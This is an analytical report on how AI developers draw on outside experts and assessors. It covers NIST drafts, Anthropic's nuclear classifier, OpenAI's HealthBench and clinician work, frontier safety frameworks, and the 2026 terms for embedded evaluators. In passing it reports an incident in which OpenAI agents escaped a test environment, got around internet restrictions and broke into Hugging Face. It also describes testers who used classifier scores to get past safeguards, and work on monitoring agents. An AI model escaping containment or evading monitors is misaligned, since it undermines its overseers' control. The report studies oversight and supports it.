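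The second round of comments closed on 15 March 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, an entry in a technology policy database, showed no later step as of December 2025. Both drafts were based partly on an executive order that President Trump revoked five days after NIST released the second draft. The revocation may have contributed to the delay.

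### NIST's draft on AI data centres

In July 2026 NIST published a draft on a subject much closer to SL5. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers to find threats that existing guidance misses. It responds to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which calls for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres.

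The draft, numbered *SP 800-239*, covers only the computing environment. Guo and Tomlinson left the buildings, power and cooling controls, supply chain and staff to a related project. The SL5 drafters most needed to start early in those areas, so this draft would give a developer planning a new site little help with the first decisions the developer has to make. The draft also comes at an earlier stage than a standard. It analyses threats and gives basic recommendations, and NIST intends to write security guidelines for the computing environment later.

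NIST had already adapted its controls catalogue for supercomputers in *SP 800-234*, written with other agencies, national laboratories, industry and universities. NIST's *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (2025) invited public comments on the draft until August 2025. Starting from familiar text makes the differences easier to discuss, which was one of the SL5 drafters' reasons for using an overlay.

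People had 60 days to comment on *SP 800-239*, until 25 September 2026. NIST also asked them to disclose any patents needed to follow the guidance, and it may require the owners to promise to license them on reasonable terms. This addresses the risk that a supplier recommends a safeguard, sees it become standard practice, and then charges every developer heavily for it. A private developer could also ask bidders about patents before adopting their ideas.

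### What an outsider can check

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) used a process less open than NIST's public comments but more open than the task force's closed workshops. Governor Gavin Newsom had asked a group of experts for advice on regulating frontier AI. They published a draft in March 2025 and the final report in June. They received over 60 submissions, summarised them without attribution, and explained what they had changed in response.

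| Method | Example | Open to outsiders | Hidden from outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public comments | NIST's *AI 800-1* | Both drafts and the published submissions | Why NIST accepted or rejected a particular comment |
| Unattributed summary | California report | The draft, the main arguments and the authors' account of changes | Who made each argument, and whether the summary is fair |
| Closed workshops | SL5 draft | The published text and some participants' names | Who objected to what, and why the drafters agreed or refused |

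NIST's method is the most open to outside checking, but it is poorly suited to security. NIST warns that it may have to release any comment under freedom of information law. A security chief who knows how someone could steal a model's weights will not explain how in a public submission. The task force probably heard things in private that people will not tell NIST.

That privacy means readers cannot see whose interests shaped the SL5 draft. Its acknowledgments name 19 contributors so far, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that those listed do not necessarily endorse the text. Some contributors run or work for companies that sell AI security or data-centre services. This is not evidence that anyone tilted the requirements, and people who build such systems are an obvious group to ask. But readers have no record they could use to check whether a rule favours one supplier's product.

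The draft also agrees with RAND's levels partly because some of the same people advised on both documents, which makes it weaker confirmation of those levels than an independent draft would be. Three of the draft's 19 contributors are among the experts RAND thanked in 2024, and two are from Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report.

A developer can use more than one method. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosted the task force, also sent NIST public comments on *AI 800-1* in March 2025, the month the task force began. A developer could publish its draft requirement for anyone to criticise, hear sensitive evidence in private, and then explain its changes as the EU Code's chairs did. It might write, "Two data-centre operators showed us test results for lighter shielding, and we lowered the figure."

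The task force is well placed to do this in its next version. The current one lists 17 open questions, from the strength of the shielded racks to the vetting of staff. If the task force reports what evidence it received on each question and what it changed as a result, outsiders can follow its reasoning.

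## How developers have worked with specialists and government agencies

Developers also take outside advice without publishing a draft for comment. Anthropic has worked with US nuclear weapons specialists and offered to pay outsiders for new tests, and OpenAI has recruited hundreds of clinicians. Most of what is known about these projects comes from the two companies. They chose which projects to describe, which experts to ask and which results to publish, so they would probably never report a consultation in which they ignored the experts. Their accounts are still useful because they describe how an expert's knowledge becomes a test, which public drafts rarely do.

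### The nuclear classifier

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Its specialists know which questions about nuclear technology should cause concern, but much of what they know is secret. Anthropic can see how people use its model, Claude, but has to protect their conversations, so neither side could simply give its information to the other.

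According to Anthropic, its partnership with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began in April 2024. NNSA staff spent a year trying to draw dangerous answers out of Claude in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and kept it at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email.

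To test the classifier, Anthropic needed prompts with known labels. It took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds more, some worrying and some harmless. The set had more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked them against the expected labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the cycle. This process did not require the NNSA to see any user's conversation or Anthropic to learn the secrets behind the indicators.

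The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported the overall figure on 21 August, the day of the announcement. The three figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were weapons prompts, because the 5.2% of these that the classifier missed made up 3.8% of the whole set. With 300 prompts, it would have missed about 11 of 220 weapons prompts.

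Eighty harmless prompts are too few to rule out frequent false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless nuclear conversations would have a 45% chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them. If users had 100,000 harmless conversations about nuclear topics and ten dangerous ones, that classifier would flag about 1,000 of the harmless ones and nine or ten of the dangerous ones, so only about one flag in a hundred would be correct.

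The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on part of its live traffic. Events in the Middle East had led people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of these conversations. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as discussion of the news. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's testers, who did not know it was running. This was a good blind test, but Anthropic does not report how many of the testers' attempts the classifier missed.

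The NNSA supplied much of the definition of harm and checked the test answers. Neither side published a pass mark. The classifier missed about one weapons prompt in nineteen. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on what an attacker could do with the answer, which the NNSA knows better than Anthropic. It also depends on how many students and engineers a stricter setting would inconvenience, which Anthropic is better placed to judge. Anthropic says the classifier "appears to strike the right balance" but does not say who decided what the balance should be.

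Independent checks are difficult because publishing the indicators could show attackers how to avoid them. The press reports repeat Anthropic's accuracy figure. Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar classifiers with the NNSA. Similar results from a second company, on new prompts that the NNSA had labelled, would be much better evidence for the method.

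### How HealthBench turns doctors' judgements into scores

OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of how well AI models handle conversations about health, in May 2025. OpenAI worked on it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. The test has 5,000 conversations, and physicians wrote the criteria for grading the model's reply to each. There are about 48,000 criteria in total, or roughly ten per conversation, according to The Decoder. For example, if a user describes crushing chest pain, a physician might require the reply to tell her to call an ambulance.

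With this approach, physicians write the criteria once and OpenAI can apply them to every new model. OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 does the grading. OpenAI found that its grades matched physicians' grades about as often as physicians agreed with one another. GPT-4.1 is therefore a reasonable stand-in for a second physician, but the comparison cannot be used to determine who was right when physicians disagreed. GPT-4.1 was also one of the models OpenAI tested, so it graded its own answers.

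An average score can hide dangerous failures. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, notes that performance on HealthBench fell by a third in the worst case, and that models were still unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information. With a drop of that size, a model that averaged 60 would score 40 in the worst case. It would pass a threshold of 50 only if the threshold applied to the average, so the requirement has to specify which score counts.

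Comparing models with doctors does not provide an obvious pass mark either. In September 2024, physicians could improve older models' answers by editing them. By April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3, both OpenAI models, scored higher than physicians. A developer that had chosen "as good as a doctor" as its target would have met it, but physicians who wrote answers without a model's help had scored lowest in the earlier test. Their scores may have been low simply because they wrote shorter replies, since completeness is one of the five qualities that HealthBench grades.

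OpenAI also released a "consensus" version with only the criteria that most of the physicians who reviewed them considered appropriate. This version is well suited to setting a firm requirement because a developer could not easily dismiss a failure as one doctor's opinion. But it leaves out the questions on which doctors disagree, and some of those may be where patients most need careful advice.

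Outsiders can check HealthBench more easily than the nuclear classifier because OpenAI published the conversations and criteria. The UK AI Security Institute includes the test in an open collection, along with a version for checking the grader (*HealthBench*). In Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, Nigam Shah, who works on another medical benchmark, MedHELM, called grading against physician-written criteria "a very good way to do such evaluations". Rerunning the test can confirm a model's score, but finding out whether a higher score means better care would require a study of patients.

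### Clinicians and conversations about mental distress

Later in 2025 OpenAI used a similar network of clinicians to help decide how ChatGPT should respond to people in mental distress. More than 170 of the network's nearly 300 physicians and psychologists wrote ideal replies, analysed or rated the model's replies, or gave general advice, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

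OpenAI turned this advice into guides that it calls taxonomies, which describe sensitive conversations and the replies it does and does not want. For example, if a frightened user says that aircraft are putting thoughts into his head, the model should take his fear seriously without agreeing that this is happening. OpenAI trained the model on these guides and measured how often its replies followed them.

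OpenAI brought in outside experts fairly late, at the third of five steps, to review its definitions after it had defined the problem and begun to measure it. It says the clinicians validated its choice of areas to focus on. They might have chosen the same areas themselves, but an open first round, as in the classical Delphi method, would have given them a better chance to name a harm that OpenAI had missed.

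The table gives OpenAI's results for an updated version of GPT-5. Clinicians compared it with an older model, GPT-4o. The baseline for the automated tests and live-traffic estimates was an earlier version of GPT-5.

| Subject | Weekly users showing possible signs | Fall in undesired replies, rated by clinicians | Compliance in automated tests | Estimated fall in non-compliant replies in live traffic |
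|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 39% (677 replies) | 27% to 92% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 52% (630 replies) | 77% to 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 0.15% | 42% (507 replies) | 50% to 97% | About 80% |

The new model would have met a requirement of 90% compliance in the automated tests in all three areas. The clinicians' ratings were less favorable. In difficult conversations about psychosis and mania, they found 39% fewer undesired replies than with GPT-4o, so the new model still gave such replies about three-fifths as often. These results do not contradict each other, because the comparisons use different models and different sets of conversations. However, a developer could make the same update look excellent or merely better depending on which result it put in its requirement.

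Clinicians agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable 71–77% of the time. OpenAI calls this agreement "fair" but does not report what share of replies the clinicians approved, which affects how often they would agree by chance. Two clinicians who each approved half the replies at random would agree 50% of the time. If they each approved only 20% at random, they would agree 68% of the time, and an agreement rate of 71% would be barely better than chance.

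Clinicians can disagree this often without OpenAI having exaggerated the improvement. Suppose each clinician misjudges 15% of replies at random. Two clinicians would then agree about 75% of the time, much as OpenAI's did. If undesired replies really fell from 50% to 20%, the clinicians would report a fall from 50% to 29%, understating the improvement. This assumes that each reply has a right label that clinicians sometimes miss. If clinicians instead disagree about how firmly to contradict a delusion, the result depends more on which clinicians OpenAI invited.

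The live-traffic figures are also fragile because they count rare events. By OpenAI's estimates, about 700 in every million weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 1,500 show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations can change the results a lot, and that its future figures may not be comparable with these. A developer that wanted to hold itself to a 65% reduction would have to keep using the old measurement method alongside any new one.

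OpenAI made one lasting change to its requirements by adding emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to the standard safety tests for future models, but it did not announce a score that would block a release. Its later work on self-harm and harm to others addresses danger that becomes clear only over several messages, which a test of single replies can miss. OpenAI tried giving the model "safety summaries" and reported that, in everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without them. It may explore similar methods for biology and cyber safety, where an attacker could also spread a request over many messages.

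### Anthropic's call for outside tests

In the nuclear and clinical projects, the developer chose its experts and designed most of the work. Anthropic left more to outsiders in July 2024, when it offered to fund tests that other organisations would develop. It explained in *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations* that demand for good safety tests was growing faster than supply.

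According to The Stack, the call covered three areas: assessments of AI safety levels, measures of advanced capabilities and safety, and tools for building tests. Safety levels are the tiers of protection in Anthropic's policy, so applicants could supply tests to show when a model needed the next tier. The subjects included cybersecurity and models' ability to act autonomously.

Anthropic set fairly specific criteria for a good test. GrantExec's *Anthropic AI Model Evaluation Initiative*, an entry in a grants database, says tests should be well documented and should not duplicate material in the model's training data. Ideally, they would also include an expert-level baseline and varied task formats. For a safety test, a high score had to be convincing evidence of a real risk. Applicants could choose the tasks and propose how to score them.

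The condition about high scores was probably the hardest to meet. An applicant in 2024 could have written difficult questions, found experts to answer them, and still produced something like Anthropic's quick biology tests, where a model's passing doesn't show that the risk is high.

Anthropic offered to fit the funding to each project and to have its own specialists help applicants improve their tests. Successful applicants are paid for their ideas, which avoids the complaint from bidders in UK competitive dialogues that they were providing free consultancy. But the arrangement also gives Anthropic considerable influence over tests of its own models. A team that hopes for more funding has little reason to propose a test that Anthropic would find inconvenient, even if nobody at Anthropic asks it to hold back.

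The call is evidence of what Anthropic wanted from outsiders in 2024, but not of what it learned from them. The call's effect on Anthropic's requirements would depend on which tests Anthropic funded, whether it still uses them, and whether any of them changed a threshold or delayed a release. The announcement came too early to report any of this, and the grants entry leaves the size and number of awards blank.

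### Outsiders in the frontier safety frameworks

Outsiders helped build tests in these projects, but a developer also has to decide how much risk to accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, including commitments to involve outsiders in that decision. A score of 0% meant that the framework did not mention the practice, 10% that it barely acknowledged it, and 100% that it met the highest standard.

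One criterion was whether companies consult the public, or seek guidance from regulators where available, when they set the level of risk they will tolerate. Eleven companies scored 0%. Google DeepMind scored 10% for saying that it draws on "relevant high-quality research" and information from industry forums. That score is generous, because neither involves consulting the public or a regulator.

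The table compares this criterion with others that involve outsiders.

| Commitment in the framework | Highest score | Companies scoring 0% |
|---|---|---|
| Consult the public or regulators about acceptable risk | 10% (Google DeepMind) | 11 |
| Have outsiders look for unknown risks before release | 10% (Amazon) | 11 |
| Have outsiders vet the design of capability tests | 25% (G42 and Magic) | 6 |
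| Have outsiders repeat capability tests | 50% (Anthropic) | 5 |
| Use external auditors | 90% (G42) | 1 |
| Share information with other companies and governments | 90% (G42 and Anthropic) | 1 |
| Let outside evaluators report without interference | 0% | 12 |

Companies promise very little outside influence over what counts as a risk or how much risk is acceptable. They promise more when outsiders check work already under way or when the company reports to a government. Anthropic, for example, committed to outside review about once a year but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had compared a model with its threshold without considering whether the threshold was too high.

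Consulting the public or regulators also has almost no effect on a company's overall rank, because that criterion carries less than 1% of the total weight. Anthropic could have gone from no consultation to perfect consultation and raised its score from 34% to only about 35%. Readers need the individual scores to see how much a company listens to outsiders.

SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, so G42's high scores deserve some caution. The researchers disclosed this and published their reasons for every score. They read only the companies' frameworks, so the scores are good evidence of what companies have promised but weaker evidence of what they do. For example, a company that consulted a regulator privately would score 0% if its framework did not mention the consultation, and the NNSA and clinician projects would count only if they appeared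 in a framework.

### What changed when companies revised their frameworks

Companies can use revisions to show that they have taken advice, but readers often cannot tell whether they did. The SaferAI researchers compared successive versions from Google DeepMind and xAI and found that both companies had weakened some commitments without a clear justification. Google DeepMind's version 2.0 had a threshold for models that speed up AI research, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace as an example. Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". Google DeepMind may have learned that the number was a poor guide, or an outside expert may have persuaded it to drop the number, and a sentence of explanation would have told readers which.

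xAI's changes are more worrying. Its draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds in cyber tests, and in August it published a final framework without them. The timing does not prove that xAI dropped the thresholds because of Grok 4, but it is what one would expect to see if it had. The final framework also said that xAI "may" involve outside testers where the draft had committed it to outside testing of its safeguards.

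The third version of Anthropic's policy removed the company's promise to pause development on its own, which was a major weakening. Anthropic handled this version better in one respect, by publishing a long explanation that cited an outside source, a RAND report, for one judgement. But citing a published report is easier than asking its authors to criticise a draft, and it gives them no chance to object to how the company uses their work.

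### From government tests to requirements

Government testers could affect requirements more directly because they see models and safeguards that the public cannot. In August 2024, NIST announced that the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. These gave the institute access to major new models before and after release. It planned to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements, though the companies remain free to reject it.

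Anthropic says it gave government testers at CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute direct access to its classifiers' scores, so they could see how close each attack came to getting through and adjust the next one. The company and the testers communicated daily during critical periods. Anthropic fixed weaknesses that the testers reported, and concluded that sustained collaboration finds more complex weaknesses than a single evaluation.

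Fixing a flaw that testers find improves the safeguard but doesn't change the written requirement. Suppose government testers take six hours to get past a filter that blocks help with biological weapons. The company repairs the filter, but its policy still requires only that safeguards be strong. A year later, another team could break a new filter in two hours, and the company would not have failed any test it had set itself.

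The company could instead write the finding into its policy. It might require each new filter to withstand 40 hours of attack by a team of the same size, and block the release if the team breaks through sooner. It would also have to specify the testers' access, because testers who can see classifier scores will probably break through faster. The testers could help choose the number of hours, since they know how much harder a filter becomes to break after a repair. They would also know if the company later lowered the number, but under the present agreements they could do little except complain.

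## How the terms for outside assessors were negotiated in 2026

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies as embedded assessors, with access to internal models, records and staff. Nobody had yet settled what the assessors would examine, what they could see, or what the company could remove from their reports, so the companies then had to negotiate these terms with the organisations that would do the work. The terms on removing material mattered because an outside tester has more influence over a developer if it can tell the public what it found.

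### METR's procedure with four developers

The negotiators had a recent example to work from. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Each also supplied non-public information, for example about how it monitored its agents. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote one public report on all four. The companies saw a draft a week before publication and could comment, but had no right to approve the text.

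Under this procedure, the company can remove evidence from the report but cannot change the assessor's conclusions. This protects trade secrets, but readers may get a conclusion without the evidence for it. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR says companies removed some interesting details that supported its key claims, and it did not mark where.

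A company could also withdraw silently until it approved the release of its non-public information. If five companies had started and the one with the worst private report had left, readers would have seen a report on four and had no reason to ask about a fifth. In the economic models of disclosure, silence counts against an adviser only if the listener knows there is something to disclose, and a silent withdrawal hides that.

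METR offered this exit partly because it depends on good relations with the companies. It says it set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions for the same reason, and that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It stands by its conclusions. An assessor that needs to be invited back will probably always make some judgements like these, so its written terms matter more than those of an inspector with a legal right of entry.

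Other assessments that year had stricter terms. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post about it, as METR (2026) disclosed in its opening note. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each placed one researcher at OpenAI to look for weaknesses in how it monitored internal agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers worked under escort on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers could not independently disclose the redactions. The researchers said they expected more transparency in future.

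### A promise of employee-like access

The September pledges followed a serious incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood investigated at OpenAI's offices, where they planned to spend two days but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data, according to Reuters. If their agreement had limited them to the evidence provided on the first day, they would have had to work from the incomplete set.

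Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

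"Employee-like" is as vague as "meaningful" is in a biological threshold, because employees of an AI company have different levels of access. Someone in the billing department may have no access to unreleased models, while a senior researcher can run experiments on them. That same month, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposed giving assessors the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers, who study whether models follow their developers' intentions. The company would grant any request for more access unless it had a specific reason to refuse, which it would share with the assessor. This definition is much closer to a firm requirement, because someone could compare an assessor's permissions with those of a particular employee.

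President Trump and leading AI executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence in late September. It lists independent evaluation among four safety measures, but Reuters reports that it does not explain how the evaluations should work. That month, evaluators published their own minimum conditions in a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation.

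In September, Anthropic also named Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator. What evaluators could see and how they would report was still undecided. Naming the firm early gave Anthropic someone to negotiate the terms with, but made it awkward for Faculty to withdraw if it disliked those terms.

### The October talks

The companies soon asked for more control than their leaders had suggested. Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as recently as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. According to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

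Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions, although METR and Redwood did not have the right to disclose this in the summer's monitoring test.

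Anthropic's right to approve new firms' reports is hard to reconcile with publication "without editorial control". Its reason was that new reviewers need time to learn how its models operate and to establish a working relationship. A newcomer could misread a log or accidentally reveal a secret, but a right to correct errors and redact secrets would deal with both problems. A right of approval also lets Anthropic block an accurate report. New firms have the most reason to please the company too, because a good relationship could move them into the group that publishes without approval. Faculty would presumably start under this rule if Anthropic counts it as new.

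### What OpenAI agreed with four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes general protocols on scope, on-site security, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. Many important terms differ between assessors.

The tables draw on the announcements by Transluce and Apollo Research, OpenAI's announcement as quoted in the newsletter thezvi, and press reports. A reinforcement learning run is a period of training in which the developer rewards a model for good results.

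| Assessor | Scope | Duration | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors | Four months | Selected models, some unreleased, with training data, monitoring records and approved employees |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Unclear | Saved versions of the model and records of its behaviour, from that run only |
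| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Unclear | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| Faculty, at Anthropic | Unclear | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Undecided when Anthropic named the firm |

| Assessor | Choice of people | Redaction | Publication |
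|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | OpenAI selects the employees it may speak to | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Two reports |
| METR | Unclear | General protocols | General protocols |
| Transluce | OpenAI approves the staff whom Transluce sends | OpenAI may request it for intellectual property and other non-public information | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
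| Goodfire | Unclear | General protocols | Findings as the work progresses, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| Faculty, at Anthropic | Anthropic chose the firm | Undecided when Anthropic named the firm | Undecided when Anthropic named the firm |

The assessors did win some useful rights. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that its staff can ask for more access as they work, and that OpenAI decides whether to give it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. Readers can therefore draw their own conclusions from what OpenAI withheld. In METR's exercise in the spring, by contrast, a company could have left without readers hearing of it.

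Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right, which it calls "meta-transparency", to explain the conditions and limits of Apollo's work. Apollo Research and Transluce are both allowed to tell readers if redactions affected their conclusions. METR and Redwood had no such right over the summer, so the terms improved within a few months. The improvement may have come from the evaluators' bargaining, the publicity about the October talks, or the wider alarm after the Hugging Face incident.

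Transluce can also escalate a disagreement, first to its contact at OpenAI, then to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly, and will send it the complete, unredacted findings. This is better than letting the team under review decide, but the committee is still part of OpenAI's governance. In the September proposal, Charnock and colleagues wanted the most serious unresolved concerns to go eventually to a government body.

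The restriction on internal-only models could matter a great deal. Suppose Transluce found that OpenAI's test for deception worked on a released model but failed on a more capable model that only OpenAI's staff could use. The committee would learn of the failure, but the public report could describe only the success. Transluce has disclosed the restriction, so careful readers would know it exists, but they would not know that the report had left out a failure because of it.

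Under OpenAI's rule on conversations, Apollo Research cannot publish information that rests on a discussion with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If, for example, an engineer mentioned that a monitor was off for two days during training, Apollo Research could look for the gap in the records or ask OpenAI for a formal statement. If the records did not settle the matter and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo Research could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions.

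Such a rule is reasonable because employees can be wrong, and a formal statement, unlike a remark over lunch, is something the company can be held to later. But the rule works badly where conversations are most useful, which is for practices that leave few records, such as managers discouraging staff from raising concerns.

### How far this is from employee-like access

Transluce says that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access, so OpenAI has not fully met Altman's promise. It is less clear whether these agreements are a step towards meeting that promise or a replacement for it.

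According to NPR, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors had very narrow access. She said only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on Apollo Research's approved list contacts the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This may discourage employees from sharing concerns. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

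Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also called the agreements a retreat, according to thezvi. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that outside auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access the week he left. He had asked colleagues why they were having these conversations, given what Altman had already promised. The three were closely involved with the Hugging Face investigation, so they know a lot about how OpenAI treats assessors, but they are also in dispute with the company. OpenAI ostensibly dismissed them for improperly sharing information in an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were fair, they could make other employees more careful about what they tell assessors.

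METR had asked for broader access than it received. In October it proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour. It wrote that independent experiments would ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", as quoted in Mother Jones. This included training code and OpenAI's simulation tools, and METR also wanted to analyse internal incidents. OpenAI instead gave it access to one training run, the largest, and acknowledged in a footnote that this was less expansive than METR's proposal. METR sets its own priorities within that run. A second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on the two sides agreeing on its scope.

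Examining one training run may be enough to find serious problems, but it cannot show how common they are. If OpenAI had ten large runs and a fault affected three of them, an assessor who examined one at random would have a 70% chance of missing the fault. The largest run is a better choice than a random one if bigger runs produce more dangerous behaviour, but an assessor who examined only that run would still miss a fault in how OpenAI handles smaller runs.

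The scopes also leave out verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices, which was why Amodei had wanted embedded evaluators. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks this for OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues had said that an embedded programme should at least cover monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions that restrict those agents, and model alignment. The November agreements are strong on alignment and cover some monitoring, but none appears to focus on permissions, even though the Hugging Face incident began with agents getting around restrictions on their internet access.

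Two papers from January 2026 offer other ways to judge the terms. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it and the time allowed. At the paper's first level, evaluators can question a model and see its outputs but know little else. At the third, they can examine and modify its inner workings and have comprehensive information.

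The OpenAI agreements combine features of different levels. Transluce seems to have first-level access to the models, because it can question them and read their chains of thought, but it has much more information than that level implies. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), has model access closer to the third level. All the announced durations are long by past standards. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the longest category in their classification is anything over 20 business days. Apollo Research now has four months at OpenAI. The levels are for tests of dangerous capabilities, though, and looking for hidden misbehaviour may well take longer.

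Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, instead rank audits on four levels by how much confidence they justify. Level 1 is the best of current practice. Level 2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more non-public information, less reliance on what the company says, and an assessment of the company as a whole. OpenAI's agreements provide much of that information and, through independent experiments, somewhat reduce reliance on the company's claims. But four separate studies of models and tests do not assess the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, so it would be unfair to criticise OpenAI for not reaching them.

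These proposals come partly from people with a stake in them. The auditing paper's many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Evaluators tend to think companies should give them more access, and they also have the most experience of what goes wrong without it.

### The developers' case for limits

The companies have proprietary information worth protecting, and they feared that embedded assessors could take it to rivals, according to the people who spoke to Reuters. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the assessors at work and barring assessors embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

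An assessor that holds the secrets of several rival developers is an obvious target for theft. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its public systems, though it believed that they reached no sensitive information. In their January paper, Charnock and colleagues add that someone with access to a company's safety classifiers would learn how to get past them, and that evaluators could unintentionally carry know-how between companies. They think escorts, temporary accounts and limits on who sees what can probably deal with most of these risks.

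Security concerns are a better reason to have assessors work on site than to narrow their access. Letting an assessor read a sensitive document on a company device in a supervised room carries much less risk than sending it out. OpenAI already provides Transluce's staff with devices on site. Giving access to Slack is harder because it mixes safety discussions with business plans and private matters that assessors don't need to see. Assessors could read only selected channels, such as those where staff discuss alarms from the monitoring system. Charnock and colleagues' September paper lists messaging channels among the kinds of access a company could provide.

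Developers also have legal reasons for caution. California sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". A company facing such a case will worry that an assessor's notes could be used in court. It can reduce that risk by agreeing in advance how to handle legal demands for documents. If it limits what assessors can learn, it also loses warnings that might have prevented the next incident.

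A ban on working for two developers could hinder assessors such as METR, which published reviews of parts of Anthropic's August risk report in October and November, around the time OpenAI was settling its agreements. If a ban applied only to individuals, METR could send different people to each company. If it applied to whole organisations, METR might have to choose between developers, which could make it harder to repeat the spring assessment, which covered four. METR had tentatively planned another for late 2026.

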